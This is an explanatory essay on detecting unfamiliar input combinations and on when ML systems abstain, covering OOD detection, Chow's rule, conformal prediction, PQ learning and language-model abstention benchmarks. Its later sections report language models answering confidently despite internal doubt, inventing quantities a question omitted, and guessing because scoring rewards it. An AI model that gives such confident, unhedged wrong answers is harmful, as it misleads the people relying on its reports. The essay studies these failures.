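*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the procedure can use as many examples as each situation requires. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

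Covering the familiar inputs can take an impractical number of examples. If those inputs fill the whole range of 20 measurements, each running from 0 to 1, and τ is 0.1, covering them takes more than 10²¹ examples. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be one reason detectors work as well as they do.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a positive result for familiar data that have a continuous density and form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two familiar points is also familiar. The convexity assumption doesn't suit many novel combinations. If driving data contain snowy mountains and sunny beaches, a snowy beach might lie halfway between them, and would then be familiar under this assumption.

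The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. The theorems still allow a detector that reliably flags kangaroos on city streets. The conditions for success are most plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but a novel combination may differ in neither.

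### Half a million false alarms

Suppose one case in 100,000 is a compound event, and a detector catches 95% of these events while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary cases. Ten million cases contain 100 events, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 500,000 ordinary cases, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real.

This would be an excellent detector by current standards. Its AUROC would be 99% if the scores of events and ordinary cases followed bell curves of equal width. The best result on either near-OOD set in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues was 96.7%.

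A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more events. Under the same assumption about the bell curves, the results for ten million cases are:

| Ordinary cases flagged | False alarms | Events caught, out of 100 | False alarms per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 95 | 5,300 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 83 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 58 | 170 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 16 | 6 |

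Even in the last row, where the detector misses 84 events, false alarms outnumber real ones by six to one.

Standard benchmarks are too small to measure such low rates. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 familiar test images for ImageNet. By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms on any of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 15,000. That would produce about 670 false alarms in ten million cases, far more than the number of events.

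An imperfect detector can still be useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm. At the 5% threshold, an alarm multiplies the odds of a compound event by 19 (95% divided by 5%). A developer looking for rare scenes to add to the training data could review the flagged 5% of recordings and find 95 of the 100 events. The same detector would be of little use for deciding when a car should stop in the road.

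Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. In that case, they would catch about 90 events and raise 25,000 false alarms, or about 280 for each event caught. But two detectors that use the same network's features are unlikely to make independent errors, because an ordinary scene with odd features can trigger both.

### Unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar appearance?

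Most benchmark results so far concern new classes of object, but a novel combination usually consists of known classes. *Full-spectrum* benchmarks are somewhat closer to this case because they also include known classes with a changed appearance. If "dog" is a known class, a detector has to accept a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog, and still reject an animal from an unknown class.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier methods were nearly perfect on a classic benchmark based on handwritten digits but did much worse when the familiar images included changes in appearance. A score based only on low-level image statistics was also nearly perfect on the classic benchmark, so a detector could succeed there without recognising any objects.

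More recent results show the same pattern. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) compared ten detectors on ImageNet using DINOv2 features. The best earlier detector's average AUROC fell from 87% on the standard benchmark to 74% on the full-spectrum one, and the energy detector's fell from 81% to 67%. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes similar to the known ones, the energy detector scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also found that full-spectrum detection was difficult for every current approach, although training on altered images helped in both the standard and full-spectrum settings.

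A full-spectrum benchmark can be misleading because it counts every flag on a known class as a false alarm, even if the classifier's answer is wrong. In a separate test by Dai and colleagues with 200 classes, a standard classifier got 94% of ordinary images right but only 45% of artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. If a detector had flagged all the renditions, more than half of its flags would have caught an error, but the benchmark would have counted every flag as a false alarm.

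Another problem with these benchmarks is that familiar and unfamiliar images may differ in style as well as content. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies similar changes in appearance to both groups, so that style is less useful for telling them apart.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, separated the effect of new classes from that of changed appearance by collecting 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same source as the familiar ones. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks and found that modern detectors responded more strongly to changed appearance than to new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the image's familiarity ranking by almost 40% with two of the detectors. Detectors responded strongly to changes in appearance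 even on untrained networks, so part of the signal doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

This sensitivity could help flag a novel combination that also looks unusual, such as a junction in heavy rain. But it wouldn't distinguish a harmless change in the light from a police officer whose signal changes what the car should do.

### Two tests closer to novel combinations

Dai and colleagues designed a detector, OCO, based on the objects that appear together in an image. It divides the image's features among six *slots*, assigns one of the known classes to each slot, and checks whether the resulting list of classes and counts occurred in training. With 200 known classes, 55% of familiar test images produced a list that contained several classes and had occurred in training. For iNaturalist, a set of very different images, 68% produced a list that had not occurred in training.

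But a new list only determines which formula OCO uses to score an image. For new lists, the score is the confidence of the most confident slot. If "camel" and "wardrobe" were both known classes, a clear photograph of a camel beside a wardrobe could produce a new list and still pass as familiar.

The lists are also only loosely related to the objects in the image. In one photograph of a dog, the network assigned "slug" and "stick insect" to some of the slots. Six slots and 200 classes allow about 96 billion lists, so many ordinary images will produce one that never occurred in training. OCO had the best average AUROC on DINOv2 features, at 88% on the standard benchmark and 77% on the full-spectrum one, but neither benchmark tests new combinations of known objects.

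Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested familiar parts in unfamiliar arrangements. For one test, they used an image generator to create objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. For the other, they regrouped ImageNet classes that have similar parts in different arrangements. Their detector, CoOD, uses a language model to list the parts of each class, finds those parts in the image, and compares their appearance and positions with those in training images. The table shows AUROC:

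| Detector | Parts in impossible positions | Similar parts, different arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, using CLIP | 55% | 69% |
| Energy | 59% | 66% |
| ViM | 76% | 56% |
| CoOD | 94% | 75% |

The existing detectors did poorly, which supports the concern that good results on new classes don't carry over to new arrangements. CoOD shows that a detector can do better if it represents the arrangement explicitly. The first test favours it somewhat, since the researchers created the images by moving named parts and CoOD looks for named parts. Even on that test, its FPR@95 was 46%, so it accepted almost half of the impossible objects. It also processed only 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for the confidence detector.

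Both tests concern the parts of a single object. At the crossroads, the lights, the officer and the rain are all where they should be. The danger comes from what the officer's signal means when the lights are out, and checking the positions of parts can't detect that.

### Predicting errors instead

To prevent mistakes, a system could try to predict when its answer will be wrong. In this approach, called *failure detection*, the goal is to flag wrong answers and accept correct ones, however ordinary or strange the image. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that no modern OOD detector beats the model's plain confidence score on this task.

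Part of the reason is that a detector should flag misclassified familiar images if its task is to catch errors, but not if its task is to detect new classes. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 familiar images wrong, and also receives 100 images of new classes, which it always gets wrong. Detectors A and B both flag the same 80 new images, but A also flags 100 of the misclassified familiar images, while B flags only 10. B is better at detecting new classes, because it raises 10 false alarms and A raises 100. But A catches 180 of the 300 errors, while B catches only 90. According to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, modern detectors improved on earlier benchmarks as B does, by no longer flagging misclassified familiar images.

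Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple scores based on the output probabilities detected misclassified images best for both main types of image network.

Predicting errors also reduces the base-rate problem, because errors are more common than compound events. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of ordinary cases and 60% of compound events. Ten million cases that include 100 compound events would then contain about 100,000 ordinary errors and 60 errors in compound events. If a predictor caught 95% of errors and flagged 5% of correct answers, about one in six of its alarms would be right, compared with one in 5,300 for a compound-event detector with the same rates.

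But those 60 errors are less than 0.1% of the total, so the predictor could miss all of them and still catch 95% overall. Plain confidence is especially likely to miss them when familiar cues support the wrong answer, as the dark shop windows did at the crossroads.

Training a separate model to predict errors doesn't avoid this problem, because that model needs examples of the errors it is supposed to predict. If its training data contain no scenes with both dark lights and an officer, it can't learn from them that the car gets such scenes wrong.

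A check for unfamiliar combinations needs less information than an error predictor. It could flag rain with worn tyres because the two never occurred together in training, provided both conditions were recorded. The flag's importance depends on how large the joint effect of the two conditions is. The training data would be the same whatever the size of that effect, so an error predictor trained only on those data could not tell which flags matter.

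## When should a system abstain, and what can be guaranteed?

A system should abstain when answering would have worse consequences, on average, than not answering. Applying this rule requires the probability of an error in the case at hand, which models tend to estimate poorly for rare combinations. Other methods offer guarantees that hold no matter how inaccurate the model's confidence is. But these guarantees apply to averages over many cases, and the stronger ones require data that is seldom available from a single sudden event.

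### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in research on character recognition that began in the 1950s. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give its general form. In the simplest case, every wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs ε, and p is the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then costs (1 − p) · L on average, so the system should abstain when

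(1 − p) · L > ε, or equivalently p < 1 − ε/L

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. The decision is the same at 88% and 96%, because both are above the threshold.

At the crossroads, let a wrong answer cost 50 and asking a person for help cost 5. The threshold is then 90%:

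| Scene | Model's confidence | Expected cost of answering | Decision | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark lights and an officer | 72% | 14 | Abstain | 5 |
| The same, with dark shop windows | 95% | 2.5 | Answer | 50 |

The model's answer is wrong in both scenes, but in the second its inflated confidence makes the expected loss from answering look small. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. A threshold of 96% would catch the second error, but the system would also ask for help in every ordinary scene with a confidence between 90% and 96%, where answering has a lower expected loss than asking.

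Some mistakes are also worse than others, so in the general form of the rule, the system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if even that loss is too high. Suppose driving past an officer's raised palm has a loss of 50 and waiting needlessly has a loss of 1. In the second scene, driving on then has an expected loss of about 2.4, and waiting about 0.95. The best answer is therefore "wait", although the model gives it a probability of only 4.7%. But the model also gives "wait" 4.7% at a dark junction with no officer, so the car would wait there too, possibly until the power came back.

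### Choosing which cases to answer

Developers can weigh the harm of abstaining against the harm of errors, but the two can be hard to compare, for example when errors cause injuries and abstaining causes delays. They can instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it answers and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the probabilities are known, all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank the cases by the expected loss from answering and answer those below a cutoff.

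This is *selective prediction*. Its *coverage* is the share of cases the system answers (unrelated to training coverage). Its *selective risk* is the average loss on those answers, which is the error rate if all errors are equally bad. Moving the cutoff traces a *risk-coverage curve*. A model might get 10% of its answers wrong when it answers everything and 1% wrong when it answers only the half it is most confident about.

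How good the curve can get depends on how well the system ranks its answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model is right in 80% of cases, the ideal system could answer those 80% without a mistake. If it had to answer 90% of cases, eight out of nine answers would be right.

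Recalibrating the model does little to close the gap. If a developer lowers all the confidence values but keeps them in the same order, the most confident half still contains the same cases. In tests on CIFAR-100, the common method of dividing all the scores by a constant improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles, which can reorder the cases, narrowed it most. A developer who uses Chow's rule still needs calibrated probabilities to set the threshold. But if the scene with dark windows has a higher confidence score than thousands of ordinary scenes, no threshold can exclude it without also excluding them.

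Under distribution shift, the ranking gets worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve fell further below the ideal as they corrupted images more severely, and that it was also below the ideal on tumour images from a different hospital.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that fit several answers, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike the training data. Confidence is mainly suited to ambiguity rejection, so a system that also needs novelty rejection has to add a detector score, which has the weaknesses already described.

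### Would a person do better?

Chow's rule treats the penalty for abstaining as fixed, but handing a case to a person gains nothing if they also get it wrong. In *learning to defer*, the system also estimates how well the person would do. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) states that the ideal policy sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss, including any consultation fee.

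With the same costs as before, a model that is wrong 30% of the time on some type of case has an expected cost of 15. A person who is wrong 4% of the time has an expected cost of 2 plus the fee of 5, for a total of 7, so the person should decide. If the person were wrong 25% of the time, the total would be 17.5 and the model should keep the case, even though both are often wrong.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a loss function for training a system to defer to a person, and it works with any number of classes. Training requires examples that record both the person's answer and the correct one, so it provides no direct evidence of how often the system or the person errs on combinations missing from those examples.

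Human reliability also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work assumed it was fixed, whereas real experts get tired. Their system also uses the expert's recent record, and it made better deferral decisions than earlier methods on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. That record is less informative when one operator suddenly gets questions from two hundred junctions during a storm.

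### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It doesn't require a good model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the standard "split" version. For a model that predicts stopping distances, it works as follows:

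1. Train the model on part of the data and set the rest aside for calibration. Here the calibration data are nine braking tests.
2. Record the size of the model's error in each test. In order, they might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6 metres.
3. For a 90% guarantee with n tests, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the error at that position in the list. Here 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the cutoff is the ninth error, 2.6 metres.
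4. Add and subtract the cutoff from each new prediction. A predicted 30 metres becomes a range from 27.4 to 32.6 metres.

If the new case is like the nine tests, its error is equally likely to hold any of the ten places when all the errors are ranked. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, and otherwise the range contains the true distance, so the guarantee is 90%. A 95% guarantee would also have to cover cases where the new error is the largest. The nine tests put no upper limit on that error, so the range would have to be infinite.

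For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability given to the correct answer. If the cutoff is 0.9, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 10%, and the system can abstain unless the set has exactly one member. In the first crossroads scene, the set is "treat as an all-way stop" and "wait", so the car abstains. With the dark windows, "wait" falls to 4.7% and leaves the set, so the car acts on the only remaining answer, which is wrong.

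A guarantee that 90% of prediction sets contain the right answer is also weaker than a guarantee that 90% of the system's answers are right. Suppose the system answers only when a set has one member. If 50 of 100 sets have one member and ten of those are wrong, while the other 50 all contain the right answer, then 90% of the sets are correct but 20% of the system's answers are wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to provide error guarantees for classifiers that can abstain.

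The counting argument assumes that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If all nine braking tests took place on dry roads and the next car brakes in the rain, the chance that its error is the largest is greater than one in ten.

### How a good average hides a rare group

Even with exchangeable cases, the guarantee covers only the average. (In conformal prediction, *coverage* means the share of cases whose range contains the true value.) Suppose the promise is 90% and compound events make up 0.1% of cases. If the ranges cover 90% of ordinary cases and miss every compound event, overall coverage is

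0.999 × 90% + 0.001 × 0% = 89.91%

This is less than 0.1 percentage points below the guaranteed coverage, and covering 90.1% of ordinary cases would make up for it. A test of 10,000 cases would not reveal the difference, because chance alone typically moves the measured coverage by 0.3 points. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, as long as they were right slightly more often for older patients.

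A guarantee for each individual input would solve this, but no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in work that began with *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), showed that any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every value of a continuous input. The data almost never contain two cases with exactly 12.3847 mm of rain, so we can't rule out that something different happens at that value. Statisticians can get around this by assuming that similar inputs behave similarly, but this helps only where there are similar inputs to learn from.

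Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. A crude way to meet it is to limit misses to a share α · δ of all cases. Then even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, this method has to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can achieve an essentially shorter average length. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of cases, the method has to use 99.99% ranges, and split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases for those ranges to be finite.

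### Separate cutoffs and weights

The result is discouraging because the guarantee has to hold for every possible group. If developers list the groups they care about, they can calibrate a separate cutoff for each. A 90% guarantee then needs at least nine calibration cases per group. If an event makes up 0.1% of cases, collecting nine examples takes about 9,000 cases in total. For an event that occurs in one case in 100,000, it takes about 900,000.

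Nine errors are also too few to rely on. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The cutoff is the largest of the nine errors, and there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine fall among the smallest 80% of possible errors, which would put the group's actual coverage below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with small sets, actual coverage often falls far below the promised average.

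*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of Alzheimer's disease predictions, found that high-risk patients can get poor coverage whether each group has its own cutoff or all groups share one. Separate cutoffs failed when a group had few calibration patients, and a shared cutoff failed when the group's errors were more extreme than those of the population. Rare compound events are likely to have both problems.

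*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives guarantees for the particular calibration set a developer has. In the basic version, the permitted shortfall in a group's coverage is inversely proportional to the group's frequency. With ten groups and a million calibration cases, the shortfall is about 9 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all cases, but over 4,000 points for one that makes up 0.1%, so the bound gives the rarer group no guarantee. According to the same paper, a method by Gibbs and colleagues achieves exact coverage for every listed group, averaged over calibration sets.

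*Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how common different inputs are. Suppose 1% of calibration cases are storms, and the ranges cover 90.9% of the other cases but no storms, for an average of 90%. If storms rise to 20% of cases in use, coverage falls to 73%. Tibshirani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), restore the guarantee by giving each calibration case the weight

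w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in calibration)

Each storm then counts 20 times and each other case about 0.8 times. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. By the usual estimate, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 calibration cases that include ten storms are equivalent to about 215 equally weighted cases.

The method works only under covariate shift, and every input that occurs in use must also be possible in calibration. A combination with zero frequency in the calibration data's distribution would have an infinite weight. Newer versions such as *KMM-CP* (2026) start from the same condition. The developer also needs to know the new frequencies, which usually means estimating them from many inputs collected under the new conditions.

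Labelled cases from the new conditions would be even more useful. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) is designed to keep the error rate of a language model's decisions below a target as conditions change, when a labelled batch may arrive after each change. That could work for a new season, but a storm may end before anyone has labelled a batch.

### Guarantees under any shift

Another branch of theory makes no assumption about which inputs a system will receive in use. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations* that the system must then be able to abstain, because some inputs are too far from the training data to predict. It also needs a batch of *unlabelled test inputs*, which are inputs from the conditions of use without their correct answers. The paper's example is a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019. A single COVID-19 scan might look normal, but a dense cluster of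 such scans is suspicious.

They call the goal *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The system must make few errors on Q and rarely abstain on P, but it can abstain on Q as often as necessary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of rules for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
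3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those the system still accepts.

The proof requires the correct rule to be in the family. That rule fits all the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, the search could have picked the correct rule and would not have stopped.

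Rejectron comes close to suiting the example of rain and worn tyres. Suppose a model must predict whether a car can stop within 40 metres. Rules with different values of *c*, the strength of the joint effect, all fit the training data but disagree about wet roads with worn tyres. Rejectron would find this disagreement and abstain there, even if an ordinary ensemble had missed it. But such cases must make up more than ε of the test inputs, and one in ten thousand would usually be too few.

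The amount of data required is large and depends on the family's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For d = 10, with a million labelled examples and a million test inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence an error rate of at most 6.8% on the test distribution and abstention on at most 3.4% of familiar inputs. The system could therefore be wrong every time on an event that makes up 0.1% of test inputs. The guarantee would apply to such events if they made up the whole test set, but that would take a million of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families no method can do much better. For large neural networks, d can be in the millions, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most 20% would then take about 20 billion labelled examples and 20 billion test inputs.

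Rejectron also requires finding the best-fitting rule in the family, which is intractable even for some simple families. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the system accept or reject the test batch as a whole. With high probability, the system must have a low error rate on the test distribution if it accepts, and it must accept if the test and training inputs have the same distribution.

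One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables. If rain and worn tyres never coincide in training, the average of rain × wear is zero. In a batch where they often coincide, the average is higher, even if rain and wear are each as common as before. Products of three variables can reveal new triples, but the number of products grows quickly. A single new combination in a batch of 10,000 would barely change any average, so the algorithm could accept the batch and get that case wrong without breaking the guarantee.

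The efficient algorithms need assumptions about the training data, typically that the inputs follow a bell curve or that yes-or-no conditions are independent and each hold half the time. Under the second assumption, any four conditions all hold in one case out of 16, so the theory doesn't cover the rare combinations of a few conditions that matter here.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 extend what is possible:

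- *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms that accept or reject whole batches for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.
- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made PQ learning efficient for rules that include pairwise interactions such as c·a·b. The computing time had grown exponentially with the number of conditions, and it now grows only polynomially. Their result for yes-or-no conditions still assumes that all combinations are equally common in training.
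- Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without assumptions about the training data, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Both are believed to be intractable even for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The difficulty disappears for those rules if the learner can ask for the correct answer to inputs of its choice before it sees the test batch.
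- *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to agents that imitate an expert and hand control back when their environment has changed.

### One case at a time

A driverless car can't collect a batch of unlabelled junctions before deciding what to do at the one it has reached. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory for cases that arrive one at a time, with a driverless car in unfamiliar weather as one motivation. An opponent can insert any number of strange inputs among ordinary ones. The system is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. Goel and colleagues call detecting an outlier from a single sample "nearly impossible", and their method doesn't require it.

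The system keeps track of all the rules that fit the answers seen so far. For each new input, it measures how much uncertainty would remain if each possible answer were correct. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake rules out many of the remaining rules.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, sharpened the guarantee. If the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, then over T cases

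mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected unnecessary abstentions ≤ 2T/β

where the developer chooses β. With d = 10, a million cases and β set to a million, the system makes at most 480 mistakes and about two unnecessary abstentions, however many strange inputs the opponent inserts. If the distribution is unknown and the opponent fixes the strange inputs in advance, both numbers rise to a few thousand, up to a constant factor, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in general. Essentially the same guarantee holds if the system never learns the right answer after abstaining.

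These results assume that one fixed rule from a known family determines every correct answer. They also count mistakes over the whole sequence and weight them equally. The first junction where the traffic lights are out and an officer is directing traffic is a single input, so a system could ignore the officer's signal to stop and still be well within its limit of 480 mistakes.

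## Can language models recognise an unfamiliar combination?

Language models can often recognise an unfamiliar combination, but they miss too many and raise too many false alarms to be the only safeguard. They are trained to predict text, much of it from the web. That text probably includes the rule that a police officer's signals override the traffic lights, even if no car has ever filmed an officer standing under lights that are out. Training on such text could help a model detect questions it can't answer reliably, or warn another machine, such as a car, that a scene is misleading.

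### What has a language model seen?

The developer of a driving system can list conditions and count how often each combination appears in the training images. Outsiders can't do this for most leading language models, because the developers don't disclose the training text. Even with the text, counting would be hard, because the same fact can appear on many pages in different words, and a model can infer facts that don't appear in the text at all.

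In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. They prove that after pretraining, a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least about the "singleton rate", the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, so it doesn't predict how a model will handle a combination governed by a rule, such as a police officer overriding a traffic light.

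### Questions nobody should answer

Most tests avoid the problem by asking questions that have no definite answer, whatever the training text contained. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. The questions are of six kinds:

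- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer may have changed since the training data ended;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
- the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

Only the questions about recent changes directly test the edge of the training data, which is possible because developers usually publish the data's cutoff date.

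The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. They abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but on almost none of the questions in MediQ, a medical set. Size made little difference, since a Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as one with 8 billion.

Training models to write out reasoning steps before answering made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning training had targeted. The written steps often contained doubts, but the final answer was still definite, and sometimes the model had invented a quantity that the question left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds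 of model.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the same pattern. Reasoning models tended to do worse when they should abstain than when they should answer. On average, the instruction-following versions of the same models did better at abstaining than at answering.

Part of the trouble is that reasoning models often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable even when they represent this internally, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses such a signal without retraining the model. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and makes the model ask for clarification when the user has left something out. On small open models, this worked almost as well as using a classifier that was always correct. But a signal for incomplete questions may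 not appear in the crossroads scene, because everything needed for the right answer is in view.

A model's wording is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56%.

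### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

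They propose stating a *confidence target* t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with the threshold announced in advance. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points:

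| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong marking | Average score, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

AbstentionBench provides some support for this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The model abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

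Some developers now reward abstention directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which about 3% of the tasks teach the model to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. The method compares several attempts at the same question, so a question teaches abstention only if some attempts abstain and others are wrong. The training is therefore weakest on the most consistent errors, because when every attempt is confidently wrong, there is no better one to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that lets the user set the target, whereas a fixed penalty trains the model for only one threshold.

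Current models differ widely in how often they guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. This implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to get right, and mostly abstains or answers in part. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that always abstained would score 0%.

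Better scoring changes when a model answers, but it doesn't by itself correct p, so a confident error like the one at the crossroads could still pass a 90% target.

### Right once or right every time?

A small change to a familiar problem can cause an error even when the question has an answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

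If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when only one of four tries had to be correct. Asking it the same question again would therefore reveal almost none of its errors.

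A model's success on similar questions was also weak evidence that it would answer another one correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A developer who tested only the other three questions in such a group would have found no errors.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, ignoring a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. The crossroads example is similar, because one additional fact makes the usual response to dark lights wrong. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong attempts. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's.

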